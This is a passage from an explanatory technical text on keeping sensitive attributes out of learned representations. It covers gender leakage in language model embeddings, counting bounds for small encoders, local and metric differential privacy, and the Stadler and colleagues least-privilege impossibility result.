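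| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Simai and colleagues call 56% approximately chance, so the LLaMA row still has noticeable leakage.

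They also prove that if the second network rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased representation is truly independent of the attribute, then no attacker can recover the attribute and the representation keeps as much other information as possible. The privacy conclusion only restates the independence assumption, so the real result is the one about keeping other information. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is false for professions and gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach these conditions. The statistic is computed from a finite sample, and a small value puts no explicit limit on an attacker's accuracy, so they too check their results by training new classifiers.

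### Encoders with few possible outputs

A defender can get a bound against every attacker, however complex, by limiting the encoder to a short list of outputs. Suppose the hair-colour app sends one of ten codes, and the secret is whether the user wears a wig. An attacker who sees only the code can only pick an answer for each code, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible attackers. The best one gives the more common answer for each code, and the defender can find it by counting. The XOR code has only four outputs, so a table of counts would reveal its leakage.

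The defender counts on a sample and wants a bound for all users. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far one attacker's accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen new people can fall below its true accuracy, and adding up the chances of failure over all $2^K$ attackers covers them together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best attacker's true accuracy exceeds the best accuracy in the sample by at most

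$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 10 codes, 10,000 people and 99% confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points. With 1,000 codes it is 18.7 points, and reducing it to 2.4 would take about 600,000 people.

However, ten codes can carry very little information, which may be enough to recognise hair colour but not speech. The defender also needs labels for the secret and a separate count for each secret. The bound assumes that the attacker has one code and no other information about the user.

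A less drastic restriction is to build the encoder from reversible steps whose effect on probabilities is easy to calculate, a design called a normalizing flow. A single flow would keep all the information in the input, so the defender would train one for each group and make the two groups' codes as similar as possible. From the distribution of inputs in each group, the defender could then calculate the distribution of codes and the accuracy of the best attacker. But this bound on attackers' accuracy is only as good as the estimate of the input distribution, which is very hard to get right for photographs. The phone would also need to know which group the user belongs to.

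### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn by adding randomness. In the version that suits the app, often called local differential privacy, the phone randomises its output $z$ before sending it. The method $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $z$,

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = z]$$

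So every output is almost as likely from one photo as from any other, and how close "almost" is depends on $\varepsilon$.

By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees $z$ multiplies the odds of $x$ against $x'$ by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is at most 2.72, so even odds can rise to at most about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If the user is equally likely to be any one of 1,000 people, the attacker's confidence in the right person can rise from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

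The bound does not depend on how the attacker works. A bigger network cannot help, since it can only process the $z$ it receives. Other knowledge about the user changes the attacker's starting odds, but not the maximum factor by which $z$ can change them. The bound also covers every attribute at once, because the probability of $z$ among, for example, wig wearers is an average over their photos, and the ratio of two such averages obeys the same limit. By contrast, Crafter's privacy measure depends on one particular attack.

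The limit also applies to the honest service. If ten hair colours are equally common, the best method under the definition sends the true colour with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+9)$ and otherwise sends one of the other nine at random.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest probability an attacker can reach from even odds | Highest possible accuracy on hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
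| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough for strong privacy, the app is nearly useless. It works even less well if the phone just adds noise to a long representation. The standard method adds Laplace noise to each number, with a scale equal to the largest possible total difference between two representations, divided by $\varepsilon$. For 64 numbers between −1 and 1, that difference is 128, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise scale is 128, while no number in the representation is larger than 1 in magnitude.

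*Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes metric differential privacy, a weaker definition that sacrifices less utility. It lets the probability of any output differ between two inputs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. Similar faces therefore remain hard to tell apart, but an attacker may easily distinguish very different ones.

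Repeated releases weaken the protection. If the phone sends the same photo five times with fresh noise and $\varepsilon = 1$ each time, the factors multiply, and the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of up to $e^5 \approx 148$. Averaging repeated releases also weakened FairNVT and Crafter, but here the defender knows the worst case in advance.

Related records cause the same problem and are harder to notice. Chen and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no secrets that have opposite values 98% of the time. Each goes through a mechanism with $\varepsilon = 1$. One output can raise an attacker's confidence about a secret from 50% to 72%, but both together can raise it to 86%, more than the bound for a single record allows. The combined shift is still within the bound for $\varepsilon = 2$, so a defender who adds up the budgets of related records keeps a valid guarantee. In the text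 collections that Chen and colleagues study, however, the defender often doesn't know which records belong to the same person.

Differential privacy is more common in training, where it protects the people whose data trains the model. There, $x$ and $x'$ are two training sets that differ in one person's record, and the output is the trained model. The guarantee limits every membership inference attack on that record, including attacks not yet invented. It does not protect a user who later sends a photo through the trained encoder, which may still encode that user's face in full detail. Adding noise to the representation protects that user, but not the people whose photos trained the encoder.

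### A limit on every useful representation

In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives each program only the access it needs. Several researchers have proposed applying this principle to representations, so that they reveal the answer to the task and nothing else. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a common condition no useful representation can do this, whatever method produced it.

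Their definition starts from the fact that a service which learns the task label $Y$ can infer anything the label implies. They therefore count only what the representation $Z$ adds. A representation satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for *every* attribute $S$ of the data,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of } S \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y \text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of } S \text{ from } Y \text{ alone is right}]} \;\le\; 2^{\gamma}$$

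The theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input. This holds if people who label photos sometimes make mistakes, or if the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether a face is attractive. Under this assumption, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$ can raise the accuracy of guessing the label $Y$ by a factor of at most $2^{\gamma}$ over a blind guess. So if an encoder makes guesses of the label nine times as accurate as blind guesses, it also makes some attribute at least nine times easier to guess for an attacker who already knows the label.

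The proof uses a quantity called maximal leakage, the largest gain that a representation can give on any attribute:

$$\log_2 \sum_z \max_x \Pr(z \mid x)$$

The gain on the task label cannot exceed this leakage, since the representation depends on the label only through the photo. If the attacker already knows the label, the maximum runs only over photos that could carry that label. Every photo could carry every label, so the set of photos and the leakage stay the same. The gain on the task is therefore no larger than the leakage beyond the label, which is at most $\gamma$.

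For an example of such an attribute, take 1,000 equally likely photos, 100 of each hair colour, and an encoder that sends only the hair colour. A photo's label matches its hair colour 91% of the time and is each of the other nine colours 1% of the time. The encoder raises the chance of guessing the label correctly from 10% to 91%, a factor of 9.1. Its maximal leakage corresponds to a factor of 10, because it sends each of the ten codes with certainty for some photo.

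The attribute that reaches this factor is artificial. Given a label, each photo of the labelled colour is 91 times as likely as any photo of another colour. The proof splits each of the likelier photos into 91 random sub-cases, which makes 10,000 equally likely values. An attacker guesses the value correctly once in 10,000 tries from the label alone, and once in 1,000 from the label and the code. Most of the gain comes from photos with the wrong label, where the code narrows the choice from 10,000 values to 100.

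If the photo fully determines the label, the theorem does not apply. The encoder can then satisfy the principle perfectly by sending only the label.

Stadler and colleagues also show that any representation with differential privacy satisfies the least-privilege principle with the same parameter. They conclude that least-privilege learning cannot be an alternative to differential privacy that loses less accuracy. This goes further than the theorem, which gives both the same upper bound on accuracy but does not show that both can reach it. In the ten-colour example, the colour code satisfies the least-privilege principle with a factor of 10 and gets 91% of the labels right. A differentially private method with a factor of 10 sends the right colour at most $10/19$, or 53%, of the time. The two definitions also protect against different things, because least privilege is an average over the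 population and differential privacy holds for every individual.

### Hiding one named attribute

Defenders can reply that nobody needs protection from an attacker who gets slightly better at guessing one of 10,000 meaningless values. The theorem proves that some attribute leaks, but not that anybody cares about that attribute. A defender who wants to hide gender faces only the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues proved for a single attribute, which is mild when the attribute has little to do with the task. For example, Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti tried to hide gender while predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. The two are almost uncorrelated, and every method they tested, including ordinary adversarial training, hid gender without reducing accuracy.

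Experiments by Stadler and colleagues weaken this reply. They used photographs with twelve ordinary attributes, such as smiling, heavy make-up and race, and trained a model to predict each one. For every task, the learned representation improved prediction of at least one other attribute more than it improved prediction of the task label. When they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked the most, its leakage fell but another attribute's rose, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. A user who worries about several attributes may therefore gain little from a defence that hides one of them. Stadler and colleagues accept that hiding a single attribute is sometimes possible, and suggest that a narrower definition, limited to attributes an attacker could efficiently identify, might allow a better trade-off.

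A guarantee against linear classifiers is enough if only linear classifiers will use the data, and sometimes the defender can ensure this. A company that wants to keep gender out of its own hiring model can erase it from the records with LEACE and then fit a linear model to them. If the hiring model is a neural network, the guarantee no longer holds, but the company still controls the network and can test it. Users of the hair-colour app have no such control over the service.
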